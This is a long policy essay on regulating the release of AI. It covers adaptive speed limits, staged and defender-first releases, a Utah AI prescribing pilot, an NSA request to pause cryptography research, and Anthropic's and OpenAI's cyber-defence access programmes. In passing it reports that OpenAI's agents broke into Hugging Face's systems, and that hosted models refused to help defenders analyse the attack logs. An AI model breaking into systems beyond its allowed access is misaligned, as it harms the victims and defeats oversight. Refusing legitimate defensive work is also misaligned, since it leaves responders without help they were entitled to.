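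Koh and Sanguanmoo propose an adaptive speed limit. In each period the regulator caps the scale of the technology, and the firm can choose any scale up to the cap but cannot pay to exceed it. The regulator sets the cap at the level it would choose if it ran the technology itself with only its own information. It raises the cap faster after reassuring news and holds it in place after bad news. The cap never comes down, because scaling up is irreversible in the model.

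They prove that this rule gives the best possible guarantee in the worst case, whatever the firm may have learned and however lopsided its incentives are. For example, suppose that scaling up by one step brings society a gain of 10 if the technology is safe and a loss of 10 if it is harmful. The firm gets the full gain but bears only 4 of the loss. The regulator thinks the technology is 60% likely to be safe, so it expects a net gain of 2 for society and raises the cap by one step.

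Now suppose the firm has private evidence that the chance of safety is only 20%. It expects to lose 1.2 by going ahead, so it stops, and society avoids an expected loss of 6. If its evidence puts the chance at 40%, the firm expects to gain 1.6 and goes ahead, although society expects to lose 2. Society would have faced the same expected loss under the regulator, who wanted to take the step. Because the firm cares less about the harm than society does, anything that makes the firm hold back should make society want to hold back too. So letting the firm act on its private knowledge may improve on the regulator's plan and can't do worse.

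A tax can do better than a cap if the regulator understands the firm well. In this example, a tax of 3 per step would make the firm go ahead exactly when the chance of safety is above 50%, which is what society wants. But if the firm actually bears only 1 of the loss, the same tax lets it go ahead at anything above 36%. Koh and Sanguanmoo's *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024), which considers only learning by doing, shows that losses have no upper bound without a hard limit, because a firm may stay just optimistic enough to continue at every step, long after a regulator with the same information would have stopped. They consider this most natural where harm is rare and extreme, because the firm grows more confident with each period without harm. Acemoglu and Lensman's planner relaxes its controls on the same kind of evidence, but it gives full weight to the harm if it is wrong.

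The cap can mistakenly delay a safe technology. If the regulator thinks the technology is probably harmful, a firm with good evidence that it is safe still has to wait, because the regulator can't tell that firm apart from one that is merely bolder. The cap's guarantee also covers only the worst case, and another policy may do better on average. A regulator with a fairly good idea of what firms know might reasonably prefer a tax or a more flexible rule.

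### Why the regulator would keep to it

A rule is less useful if everyone expects the regulator to abandon it. For example, a firm might scale up quickly, hoping that officials will relax the rules once the technology is in place, or officials might lose interest in punishing a firm after the damage is done. Koh and Sanguanmoo call a rule time-consistent if the regulator never reaches a point where another rule would serve the public at least as well in every case and better in some.

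Other rules can match the speed limit's worst-case guarantee, such as one with the same cap that also pays the firm to move up towards it. But once the technology is under way, the regulator would want to drop the payment, because without it the firm would be more willing to stop when it sees signs of danger. A law or some other commitment would therefore have to make the regulator keep paying. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that, if the technology has a finite number of possible levels, the plain cap is the only rule that gives the best worst-case guarantee without such a commitment.

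The result is narrow because it assumes a regulator that wants what is best for the public at every moment. Such a regulator never raises the cap because a company has lobbied it or an election is near, though those are probably the more common reasons why regulators change course.

Koh and Sanguanmoo also extend the model to a technology that can become safer over time, for instance as researchers find better safeguards. In this version, an adaptive cap is still the right kind of rule, and the regulator has another reason to go slowly. Amodei's argument for using extra time on safety work fits this version better than the basic model, where time only brings information.

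The theorems establish the form of the limit but not its level. Koh and Sanguanmoo suggest that AI may still be some way from needing any policy action, and that the 2023 call for a pause on large AI experiments was premature in hindsight, because continued scaling has taught people a great deal and more powerful systems have not done significant harm. They wrote this in June 2026, before the end of the intrusions by OpenAI's agents described earlier. Someone who supports a much tighter limit could accept both theorems. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave it to democratic debate to decide where the limits should be, who should set them and how to enforce them.

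### Learning from use

In their model, Acemoglu and Lensman assume that the planner learns at the same speed whether everyone uses the new technology or nobody does. They chose this assumption mostly for simplicity and acknowledge that early use may teach people more or add to the risk.

If learning came only from use, the planner would learn nothing during its 18-year wait and would still put the chance of disaster at 20%. Under the same adoption rule, the first sectors would then have to wait until about year 37, when the slower-growing technology would be good enough to justify that risk. The planner would do better to let a few sectors start early and watch what happened.

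*How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) makes this objection formally. Joshua Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, models two periods. In the first, a planner chooses what share of possible AI use to allow. If AI is harmful, the chance of discovering this before the second period equals that share.

Suppose full use brings a benefit of 1 per period and does damage of 3 if AI is harmful, and the planner values the second period 0.9 times as much as the first. Gans's model then gives the following amounts of use in the first period.

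| Chance that AI is harmful | No way to learn | Learning from use, reversible | Learning from use, irreversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 100% | 100% | 59% |
| 35% | 0% | 100% | 46% |
| 45% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

If the planner can undo adoption, the chance to learn is a reason to go faster. With a 45% chance of harm, it expects to lose 0.35 in the first period. But there is a 55% chance that AI proves safe, and this is worth 0.495 in the second period, so the trial pays for itself. In general, with a benefit b, damage d and a weight β on the second period, full use is worthwhile if the chance of harm is below (1 + β)b/(d + βb), which is 49% here. (Gans prints a minus sign in the denominator, but his own derivation gives a plus.)

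If adoption is irreversible, a planner who would otherwise have allowed everything becomes more careful, and one who would have allowed nothing may permit a limited trial. If the chance of harm is high enough, even a trial isn't worth the risk. In the middle row of the table, the best choice is to begin with about half of all possible use and decide on the rest based on the outcome, which is a good argument for staged release.

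Gans contrasts this with "lab learning", in which tests reveal the harm without anyone having to use the product. When lab learning is possible and adoption is irreversible, the planner has reason to wait, as in Acemoglu and Lensman's model. Gans thinks lab tests work well for things like medicines and building materials but can miss harms that depend on how people behave. A new social media algorithm may look harmless in a short test but still change behaviour once it is widely used. Generative AI in schools might discourage students at first but later give them better ways to learn.

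The right assumption therefore depends on the harm. Testers can find out before release whether a model can break into a computer network, so an authority could reasonably make the developer wait for the result. They can't find out before release whether ten million teenagers will learn less if they use it, and waiting for that evidence without allowing any use would achieve little. Learning from use is particularly unsuitable for models with open weights, because nobody can recall the weights once they are released.

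### Advance restrictions or liability

A second paper by Gans is less friendly to central control. In *Regulating the Direction of Innovation* (Gans, 2024), scientists can work on two competing technologies, either of which may turn out to be harmful. After some use has shown that one of them is harmful, the government chooses between four responses. Gans ranks them by their effect on social welfare:

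1. A ban on further research into the harmful technology is the worst. Firms can go on using the existing version, and nobody is allowed to improve it.
2. A ban on using the technology is better, because it at least stops the damage.
3. A tax equal to the known damage does at least as well as that. Firms abandon the current version but can adopt a later one if it has become good enough to outweigh the harm.
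4. Liability after the fact does at least as well as the tax, because it also makes firms think about harm that they suspect in the rival technology but that nobody has proved.

The ranking depends heavily on how large the harm is. Gans assumes the harm exceeds the benefit of one successful improvement but not of two, so more research can make even a harmful technology worth using. If the harm exceeds the benefit of two, the technology is never worth adopting, and he accepts that this strengthens the case for a ban. Many people who want a release gate have harms this large in mind.

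His bans also take effect only after evidence of harm, so he never compares liability with a rule that holds back untested products. He allows for firms that can't pay for all the damage by assuming that they never pay more than the gains from adoption. Liability still does at least as well as the tax under that limit, but this is weak evidence about a disaster whose damage is many times those gains.

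*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) provides the closest formal support for a release gate. In its model, developers differ in how risky they think their algorithms are, and the regulator can't observe their beliefs. A tax equal to the expected damage therefore does not produce the best outcome. Guerreiro and colleagues propose that the regulator first decide whether to permit immediate release or require a trial with limited use. After a trial, it either allows full release or withdraws the algorithm. In their model, this achieves the best possible result for society. Gans notes that a 2023 version of their work found that liability was also optimal if there was no limit on what a developer could be made to pay.

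The two conclusions are compatible. Requiring approval before release, with a trial stage, makes most sense for products that could cause more damage than any company could pay for. Liability makes most sense for products whose damage is limited and easy to trace. Neither model helps much when people disagree about which kind of product they are dealing with.

### What the planner is assumed to be

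Acemoglu and Lensman's planner and Koh and Sanguanmoo's regulator both pursue the public good, and their decisions are always carried out. An authority that served its own interests might use the same bans and caps to favour its friends, and none of the proofs would then apply.

Enforcement is just as important. When Acemoglu and Lensman's planner bans AI in a sector, no firm there can turn to a foreign model or to open weights it has already downloaded. If some firms could, the ban would prevent less damage while firms that obeyed it would still lose the benefits of AI, so the best ban would probably be shorter or cover fewer sectors. Koh and Sanguanmoo's cap has a similar problem, because their model contains only one firm. If a rival that the regulator can't control scales up the same technology, capping the first firm no longer limits how far the technology spreads.

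## Which applications should come first

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, a planner can correct the order of adoption by temporarily banning AI in some sectors, and ranks those sectors only by the harm each might do. People who want an authority to choose the order of AI applications usually have a different reason, that some applications make others safer. For example, if banks can detect cloned voices before voice-cloning tools are widely available, fewer customers will lose their savings.

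### Differential technology development

Sandberg's *Differential Technology Development* traces the idea of putting protection first to the followers of Mo Zi, a philosopher of China's Warring States era. They tried to talk rulers out of attacking other states, and they spread knowledge of defensive warfare, hoping to make aggressive war impractical.

Nick Bostrom gave the idea its modern form in a 2002 paper on existential risks. He thought a technology with large commercial potential probably could not be prevented, because a ban would be so hard to enforce completely. But people can influence how fast different technologies arrive, and perhaps in what order. His principle of differential technological development is to slow down dangerous technologies and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the dangers of others. In a 2014 passage that *Differential technological development*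 quotes, he adds that a technology's impact also depends on who develops it and in what context, and he mentions funding as a way to influence this. A government can follow the principle by speeding up beneficial technologies, such as better voice-clone detectors, with funding and no control over releases. Only slowing down dangerous technologies calls for something like a release authority.

In 2022 Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, in *Differential technology development*, turned the principle into a guide for research funders and regulators. Their model is climate policy, where governments have favoured low-emission technologies over others. The working-paper version of *Differential technology development* describes the aim as using the ways in which technologies reduce one another's risks, by changing their relative timing. Besides technologies that increase risk, Sandbrink and colleagues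 distinguish three kinds that reduce it. With voice cloning as the risky technology, they would look like this:

- A safety technology changes the risky technology itself, for example by adding an inaudible watermark to every cloned voice.
- A defensive technology leaves the cloner as it is but limits the damage, as a detector on a bank's telephone line would.
- A substitute technology offers much the same benefit at less risk, such as a library of synthetic voices that resemble no real person.

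This last use of "substitute" means almost the opposite of what it meant in earlier sections, where a substitute is another route to a dangerous capability. "Lower-risk alternative" avoids the confusion.

The three kinds should also be released at different times. A watermark has to be ready on the day the cloner comes out, because it is part of the same product. A detector has to come earlier, since thousands of banks must install it. A lower-risk alternative helps most if it arrives before film studios and call centres have built their businesses around the cloner.

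### When the order matters

An authority can reduce harm by choosing the order of release only if the order affects the total harm, the authority knows in advance which applications are protective and which are dangerous, and it can hold back one kind without holding back the other.

A hypothetical example shows when the order matters. Suppose a voice-cloning application gives honest users a benefit of 4 a month but enables fraud that costs 10 a month. A detector would cut the cost of fraud to 2 a month, but banks need six months to install it, and it is useful only if cloned voices are in circulation. The net benefit over a year would be as follows.

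| Order of release | Months 1–6 | Months 7–12 | Whole year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector now, cloner after six months | 0 | 12 | 12 |
| Both now | −36 | 12 | −24 |
| Cloner now, detector after six months | −36 | −36 | −72 |

Releasing the detector first helps only because banks take six months to install it. If they could switch it on overnight, releasing both at once would be best, with a net benefit of 24.

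With these numbers, an authority that mixes up the protective and the dangerous application more than 43% of the time does worse than one that releases everything together. Staying below that error rate is easy with a detector and a cloner, but much harder with some of the applications below. Delaying the cloner also backfires if criminals can get a similar one elsewhere within about ten weeks, because honest users then wait while most of the fraud happens anyway.

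Sometimes a protective application can't be built until the harmful one exists. OpenAI trained its GPT-2 detector on text that GPT-2 had written, and a voice-clone detector would probably need samples of cloned voices. This is less of a problem for an authority that controls releases than for one that controls research. A developer can build a voice cloner, give samples of its output to the people making the detector, and keep the cloner from the public until banks are ready for it.

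### The Collingridge dilemma

Dangerous applications are harder to identify in advance than the voice example suggests. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is new, society can change it easily but can't foresee its effects. By the time the effects are clear, so many people and businesses depend on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive.

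The economic models include both halves of the dilemma. In Gans's model, the planner can't learn about some harms until people use the technology. In Acemoglu and Lensman's, some sectors can't abandon the technology once they have adopted it. An authority that ranks applications before release acts when it has the most influence over the technology but knows the least about it.

Some applications are easier to judge in advance than others. It doesn't take years of experience to see that a voice-clone detector is mostly protective and a program for writing ransomware is mostly harmful. A companion chatbot for lonely teenagers is much harder to judge. It might keep some of them from despair and draw others away from their friends, and evidence from a year of use could easily reverse the authority's first guess. Sandbrink and colleagues conclude that anticipating a technology's effects and influencing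 its timing are both "sometimes viable", which seems about right. That supports a short list of applications to release first or delay, with the rest left to other rules, but not a complete ranking.

Some applications can also be protective or dangerous depending on who uses them. A program that finds flaws in software helps both the people who maintain that software and the people who want to break into it, so its place in the release order depends on who would get it. Proposals to give defenders early access therefore set the order by user rather than by application.

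Collingridge's answer to the dilemma was to prefer decisions that are easy to reverse and to keep looking for evidence that they were wrong. For AI, this favours small trials and hosted services over open weights. With this approach, a good first guess also matters less, because the authority can correct a bad one.

### One model, many applications

A general-purpose AI model is a single product, so it is harder to promote one use while holding back another than it is with the technologies in the climate example. A government can subsidise wind turbines without helping coal plants because different factories build them. But developers don't train a model's abilities separately, and progress in mathematics or programming tends to improve many of them at once. If an authority refuses to release a model because of its most dangerous use, it also holds back all the harmless uses, including protective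 ones.

A developer can partly separate a model's applications after training by making a hosted model refuse certain requests, or answer them only for customers whose identity the developer has checked. These safeguards sometimes fail, and a user who has downloaded the weights can often remove them. So the authority's ability to control the order in which applications are released depends a good deal on where it places the release gate. There are four main places, or layers.

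| Layer of the gate | What it can separate | What it can't separate |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Topics, such as code-breaking and protein design | Finding a weakness to repair it and finding it to exploit it |
| Model | More capable models from less capable ones | The good and bad uses of the same model |
| Access tier | Verified users from anonymous ones, and some kinds of request from others | Honest and dishonest purposes behind identical requests |
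| Use in a regulated profession | Narrow tasks, such as renewing a prescription and writing a new one | Anything people do without needing a professional licence |

Controlling research can stop a danger before it exists, but the authority has to guess what the research would have found. Such control is also hard to enforce, since a mathematician with access to a good model leaves little for an inspector to see. The authority can test a model once it has been built, but any decision about the model applies to all its uses.

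Access tiers fit differential technology development better, because a hospital could get a model's full biological knowledge while an anonymous user gets a restricted version. However, the provider sees only the request, and a request from a vaccine researcher can look exactly like one from someone planning an attack. Tiers also require someone to keep checking who the users are, which costs money and excludes people who can't easily prove they are trustworthy.

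The professional layer allows the finest distinctions because the law already restricts who may practise. In medicine, only licensed people may prescribe, and pharmacies turn away prescriptions from anyone else. An AI prescriber is therefore forbidden by default, and the state can permit it for one condition and one group of patients at a time. But this works only on people who need a licence.

The Collingridge dilemma applies to all four layers. An earlier gate can prevent more harm, but the authority has to decide when everyone knows less. It therefore has much poorer evidence for judging the harms that call for a gate on the model itself than for judging bad medical or legal work by licensed businesses.

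### Acne prescriptions in Utah

Utah is trying the professional layer in a pilot that began on October 5, 2026, in which an AI system from Nolla Health writes initial prescriptions for acne. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes a service that starts at $4.99 a month and has three stages of review. For the first 100 patients, a physician approves every prescription before it goes out. From then until the 500th patient, the AI prescribes on its own and a physician reviews the decisions afterwards. After that, physicians check a weekly sample.

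The limits on the application matter as much as the review. According to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), the service takes only adults, excludes severe acne, and offers only treatments applied to the skin. The AI looks at photographs of the face and structured clinical data, then selects from treatment plans that Nolla has had approved in advance. If it chooses badly, the likely result is irritated skin or a few wasted weeks, and a doctor can change the prescription. This is the kind of minor, reversible mistake that Collingridge recommended risking.

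The stages are large enough to catch common mistakes but not rare ones. Nolla reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the system's recommendations in real cases, so physicians should disagree with fewer than four of the first 100 prescriptions on average. If the AI makes a serious mistake with one patient in 200, there is a 61% chance that none of the first 100 patients is affected, and the AI would then start prescribing alone before anyone had seen the problem. By the 500th patient, the chance of having seen no such mistake falls to 8%, which seems adequate for acne cream. But if a drug could kill one patient in 1,000, there is a 61% chance that none of the first 500 would die from it, so the same three stages would be far too short.

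For this to be a staged release, the state also has to be willing to stop or go back a stage if the physicians overturn too many decisions, because patient numbers alone are not enough.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, in its *Agreement between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), relaxes specific state rules for Nolla for 12 months and states that this is not an endorsement. All other laws still apply, and a patient who suffers physical harm can still sue under them. According to its *Frequently Asked Questions*, the office must also work with the agency that regulates the industry, in this case the state's Division of Professional Licensing. This brings in people who know the profession, but it also gives a second agency a veto.

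Utah's pilots have so far come in a sensible order. The first let an AI from the company Doctronic renew prescriptions for chronic conditions, and Sheppard Mullin's *Testing the Boundaries of Artificial Intelligence in Care Delivery* dates it to January 2026. The state's page on the *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* describes these as routine renewals that follow guidelines, so a clinician has already chosen the medicine. New prescriptions came nine months later, and only for a mild condition. But companies propose the pilots, so the order depends partly on who applies and when. Utah clearly controls whether these applications are released, but it controls their order only to the extent that it would tell a company with a riskier idea to wait until the safer pilots had finished.

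*Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health* (Vaidya, 2026) calls the programme controversial and notes that the new pilots could end with AI providing medicines and care plans without human review. Utah also may not be the right gatekeeper. Sara Gerke, a law professor interviewed by ASCO AI in Oncology, says a state can waive its own requirements but not federal ones. If Nolla's system counts as a medical device, it may also need clearance from the Food and Drug Administration.

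The pilot doesn't restrict the general-purpose models that anyone can ask about their skin. This hardly matters for acne, because patients can't use a chatbot's advice to get a prescription cream.

### The request to pause code-breaking research

No intermediary, such as a pharmacist, can stop someone from using a new way to break encryption. Encryption protects bank transfers and private messages by relying on mathematical problems that nobody can solve in a reasonable time, and in 2026 AI companies began to make progress on such problems. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the US government that this progress was much faster than they had expected. The companies had not broken encryption, but they believed they plausibly could with enough computing power.

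On December 3 the New York Times reported that the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research. Faisal (2026), in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*, adds that the agency wanted any further work confined to a small team in close contact with it. VandeHei also reports a request to pause, but says it is unclear whether all the companies complied. Barrett (2026), in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*, reports that five days after the Times report the NSA was disputing such accounts and denying that it was slowing AI, so it isn't settled what the agency asked for.

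OpenAI did restrict itself. The Information's *OpenAI Tells Researchers to Steer Clear of Cryptography-Breaking Math* reports that Mark Chen, the company's chief research officer, told staff to stop using OpenAI's AI on problems that might break cryptography. Faisal dates this to mid-November. That timing would fit a request from the NSA some weeks before December, but Chen may well have decided on his own.

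In a joint statement on December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The companies said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and didn't affect the new "post-quantum" standards, which cryptographers designed to withstand quantum computers. They had reported the findings to the government and restricted access to them, and they would not publish their methods. They announced no pause, but they were strengthening safeguards so that their models, including those they use internally, wouldn't help anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

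These measures separate the dangerous use from the rest in a different way. A pause would stop the research, whereas the companies want to continue it and limit who gets the results. VandeHei reports that the NSA also occasionally slows down unreleased models. That would be much less selective here, because it would delay everything else those models can do.

The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser argued against a slowdown in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (2026), published the day before the joint statement. She supports careful disclosure, especially when people need time to fix a system, but wants to keep this separate from slowing discovery. People trust a cipher because experts have tried for decades to break it and failed. If friendly researchers stop trying, the cipher becomes no stronger, and its users find out about a weakness later. She also doubts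 that mathematical discoveries will stay within one country or a handful of laboratories. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, and the AI companies that cite her want to continue their research, but neither fact weakens her argument.

The events of that autumn partly support her. Two companies found weaknesses independently, which suggests that others could too, although both have some of the world's strongest models and a less advanced group might need much longer. The findings also did some good. VandeHei credits them with prompting the NSA to warn the public sooner than even the companies had expected, and that warning would probably have come later if the research had stopped in the spring. Anthropic and OpenAI now plan to move their own systems to the new standards by the first half of 2027.

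But the benefit of looking for weaknesses shrinks once everyone knows they must replace the old encryption. A more complete attack on it would add little to the warning and give thieves something worth stealing. According to VandeHei, some intelligence officials fear that China could steal the work from the companies, which are responsible for their own security. Goldwasser's argument about independent discovery doesn't address this risk, because a pause could prevent a theft even if it couldn't stop a rival from doing the same mathematics.

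Under differential technology development, researchers could hold back from completing attacks on the old encryption systems until most users have left them, and meanwhile try as hard as they can to break the post-quantum standards that will replace them. It is much better to find a flaw in the new standards before the world's banks have installed them. In late November, Anthropic published a new quantum attack on some of the mathematics behind these standards. Goldwasser welcomes the work and considers the attack far beyond any practical use today.

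This division is hard to supervise because the same model, and often the same researchers, could work on either problem, and an idea from one might help with the other. The small team that the NSA reportedly wanted would make supervision easier, but it would also leave the NSA, which breaks codes, partly in charge of deciding what to study and what to tell the public.

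## Whom a delayed release holds back

Delaying a release holds back only the people who can't get the same capability another way. Suppose an authority withholds a model that is very good at finding software flaws. A hospital that wants to check its own systems has to wait for approval. A foreign intelligence service might steal the weights within weeks or use a rival's model that is nearly as good, in which case the delay mostly holds back the hospital.

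Goldwasser similarly doubted that mathematical discoveries would stay within a few laboratories. Commey turns this worry into a formal model of when to release an AI system that people can use for both attack and defence.

### Commey's model

In the model, a developer has already built the system, and a planner chooses between four ways to release it:

- Under controlled access, the developer hosts the model and decides who may use it.
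- In a defender-first window, selected defenders get the model immediately and everyone can download it from a set date.
- With safeguarded open weights, anyone can download the model immediately, but it comes with default protections such as refusing harmful requests.
- With minimally restricted open weights, anyone can download it with few protections.

Three groups then use the model. Sophisticated attackers, such as state agencies and organised criminals, can look for substitutes and remove the protections from open weights. Opportunistic attackers have little skill or money, and there are more of them when access is easy. Defenders are the many separate people and organisations that maintain and protect software.

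Sophisticated attackers and defenders each find a substitute for the delayed model at some yearly rate. Commey's illustrative baseline is 0.95 for attackers, an average wait of 1.05 years, and 0.70 for defenders, an average wait of 1.43 years. Each group's total rate is the sum of its rates for separate routes, such as theft and a foreign release. A substitute also has to be good enough for the task, so a model that finds flaws may not replace one that can carry out a whole attack.

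Restricting a release gives attackers an advantage in access if, and only if, they find substitutes faster than defenders do. Commey gives earlier access more weight by discounting later access at a high rate, 35% a year. On the baseline numbers, attackers under controlled access get 73% of the access that an immediate release would have given them, while defenders get 67%.

A release adds capability only for people who would otherwise still lack a substitute for the model. After one year, that would be 39% of attackers and 50% of defenders, so an immediate release would add more capability for defenders if the model is equally useful to both groups, though attackers can gain more if it is much more useful for attack. Opportunistic attackers rarely have substitutes, so they gain almost all of the model's capability.

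In July 2026, after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face's systems, the company's response team wanted AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the intruder. Commercial hosted models refused because the records contained real attack commands, so the team finished the job on its own computers with GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model. Nobody knows how often restrictions hold up defenders in this way.

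### When open release becomes better than control

As attackers find substitutes faster, controlled access prevents less harm. In the simplest version of Commey's model, open release becomes better than control once the attackers' yearly rate passes a threshold, a*:

a* = ρ × θ/(1 − θ)

To see what θ means, suppose sophisticated attackers would do total harm of 100 if they had the model from the first day. Suppose also that the other effects of release add up to a net benefit of 40. These are the benefits to defenders and ordinary users, minus the harms from opportunistic misuse and from being unable to undo the release. If attackers could never find a substitute, release would leave society 60 worse off, and θ is that loss divided by the harm of 100, or 0.6.

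The threshold is then 0.525 a year, so release is better if attackers would wait less than 1.9 years on average. If the other effects were worth only 20, that limit would fall to about nine months.

There isn't always a threshold at which the better choice changes. If opportunistic misuse outweighs all the benefits of release, control is better however quickly sophisticated attackers find substitutes. If the other effects are worth more than 100, release is always better. So attackers' ability to find substitutes isn't enough on its own to justify release.

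### How long a defender-first window has to be

Commey also gives a formula for the chance that a defender-first window works, with protection running before attackers find a substitute and before the public release:

d/(d + a) × (1 − e^(−(d + a)t))

Here d is the yearly rate at which defenders finish deploying, a is the yearly rate at which attackers find substitutes, and t is the length of the window in years. The fraction d/(d + a) is the chance that defenders would finish first if the window never closed. The part in brackets is the chance that at least one side finishes before the window closes.

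In the baseline, d is 2.5, which means defenders need 4.8 months on average, and a is 0.95. The chance is then 72% × 25%, or about 18%, in a 30-day window and about 70% in a one-year window. If defenders are slow and attackers are fast (d = 0.5, a = 4), the chance is only 11% even in a one-year window, and an unlimited window would hardly raise it.

The main problem in the 30-day window is how slowly defenders deploy. They have an 18% chance of finishing in time, which would rise only to 19% if attackers could never find a substitute. It would rise to 56% if defenders needed five weeks on average instead of 4.8 months. A gatekeeper who can allow only a short window would therefore do best to help defenders deploy faster. Commey suggests tying the release to milestones, such as tested patches, because defenders may still be unprotected when a set date arrives.

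### Which policy comes out best

With Commey's baseline numbers, the best policy is a defender-first window of 1.72 years, slightly ahead of safeguarded open weights. That length is close to the model's two-year maximum, so it is not a recommendation.

Commey then tried 2,048 combinations of 13 inputs. Safeguarded open weights were best in 43.6% of them, a defender-first window in 31.3%, controlled access in 18.3% and minimally restricted weights in 6.8%. In nearly a fifth of the cases where the window was best, its margin was negligible.

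The combinations are spread evenly over ranges that Commey picked, and nobody has measured how likely each one is, so the 43.6% share for safeguarded open weights is not the probability that they are the right choice. Controlled access ranks first in 7.7% of combinations with narrower ranges and in 32.3% with wider ones, where safeguarded open weights rank first in 33.4%.

The result depends more on the amount of opportunistic misuse and the benefits of wider access than on how quickly attackers find substitutes. Controlled access comes out ahead in 2.5% of the quarter of cases with the least opportunistic misuse, and in 38.2% of the quarter with the most. The share of cases where it does falls from 31.5% to 6.5% as the benefits of wider access grow. The speed at which attackers find substitutes moves the share from 25.3% to 12.9%. Two people who agree about substitutes could therefore still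 disagree about release, because they expect different amounts of opportunistic misuse or value open access differently.

### The Oracle's Gambit

Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *The Oracle's Gambit*, model the race between attackers and defenders in more detail but leave out substitutes. The developer moves first and can release a new model to everyone, give it only to the defender for a chosen number of weeks, or withhold it from both sides.

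The defender and the attacker then race over one or more software flaws for 48 weeks. The defender has to find a flaw, write a patch, test it and ship it, and users take about nine more weeks to install it. The attacker only has to find the flaw and write an exploit, code that takes advantage of it. The attacker can also study a shipped patch to learn what the flaw was. Once it has a working exploit, it can attack every week, doing less damage as more users install the patch.

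The nine weeks come from industry data on how long companies take to fix flaws. Landolt and colleagues estimated the chance that each step succeeds in a given week by asking a panel of five simulated experts, all running on GPT-5.1, to judge five successive AI models from test results. The panel put the weekly chance of writing a working exploit at 14% with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and 26% with its successor in the study, Claude Mythos Preview.

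With the panel's numbers, and ignoring the route through patches, an attacker using Mythos Preview needs about 7 weeks on average to prepare an attack, while a defender using it needs about 10 weeks to ship a patch. An attacker with only Opus 4.6 needs about 12 weeks, so the defender tends to finish first. The paper's main result is that giving both sides a better model does little for the defender, who has more steps to complete, but a temporary lead helps a lot.

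For the release of Mythos Preview, the best window in the model is 24 weeks, which lowers the frequency of attacks from 0.34 under public release to 0.27. When Landolt and colleagues randomly varied the panel's estimates, a window of some length was the best choice in 80% to 95% of runs, depending on which AI model was being released.

The length is much less certain. The best window is 24 weeks if there are two flaws, but 12 weeks if there is only one. A higher cost of delay also shortens it, and there were no public data on that cost. More importantly, the attacker in this model never gets the new capability before the window closes. At Commey's baseline rate, a sophisticated attacker would have a 35% chance of finding a substitute within 24 weeks. The paper is good evidence that an exclusive lead helps defenders, but whether they can keep it depends on who else is building or stealing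 models.

### Project Glasswing

Anthropic gave defenders first access to Mythos Preview in April 2026. Under Project Glasswing, about 50 organisations that build or maintain important software got the model, but the public did not. Plushcap's *Expanding Project Glasswing*, which summarises a later company announcement, reports that Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, in sectors such as power, water and healthcare. Anthropic chose these participants itself, before US officials took over some such choices in the summer.

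The delay had no set end date. In *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from May 22, Anthropic said it hoped to release models of this class to the public soon, but only once it had much stronger safeguards. By October, according to Todd's *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part*, the company had merged Glasswing with a programme for security professionals to form three access tiers. That looks more like permanent controlled access than a temporary stage before public release.

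Organisations that could repair their own code have had good defensive results. In the first weeks, the partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 two versions earlier.

Progress was much slower for open-source software, which often depends on volunteers. By May 22, Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75. Some maintainers asked the company to send reports more slowly because they couldn't keep up.

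The backlog then grew. In September, Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, counted 202 fixes in Anthropic's public ledger against 26,153 findings. Two months later, VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) found 217 fixes against 37,966 findings, an increase of 15 fixes and nearly 12,000 findings.

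Both numbers need some correction. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, reports the 217 fixes as the whole project's result, but Mozilla alone fixed more. Anthropic's dashboard showed 421 patched flaws in September, twice as many as its ledger, and outsiders can't count the flaws that companies fixed in private code. The number of findings overstates the danger. Of the flaws that both Claude and the maintainers rated, Claude considered 91.5% serious and the maintainers only 51.3%. Some findings were duplicates or not real security flaws.

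The security expert Bruce Schneier found the lack of detail suspicious, and in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* he objects that the company is asking people to trust it. Keeping unpatched flaws secret is normal practice, because publishing them would help attackers, but it leaves outsiders unable to check most of Anthropic's claims.

Companies using Anthropic's publicly available Opus 4.7 in a security tool patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Many of these flaws were probably easier to find than the ones Mythos Preview found. Anthropic attributes the speed to the companies repairing their own code. This supports Commey's argument for broad access, since a model used by people who can change the software may protect more than a better model whose findings are waiting to be fixed.

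It is harder to tell whether Glasswing's head start prevented attacks. VulnCheck knew of only two flaws credited to Anthropic that attackers had used, out of 442 in the public catalogue. Defenders may have fixed the flaws before attackers could use them, or attackers may have had easier targets.

### Daybreak

OpenAI's Daybreak programme also gives defenders access in tiers, but it tries to reach more of them. In May 2026 its most capable tier, GPT-5.5-Cyber, was a preview for specialised work under controlled conditions. According to CyberScoop, the company doesn't think it is practical or appropriate to "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". But OpenAI verifies users, so it still decides who gets the strongest tools.

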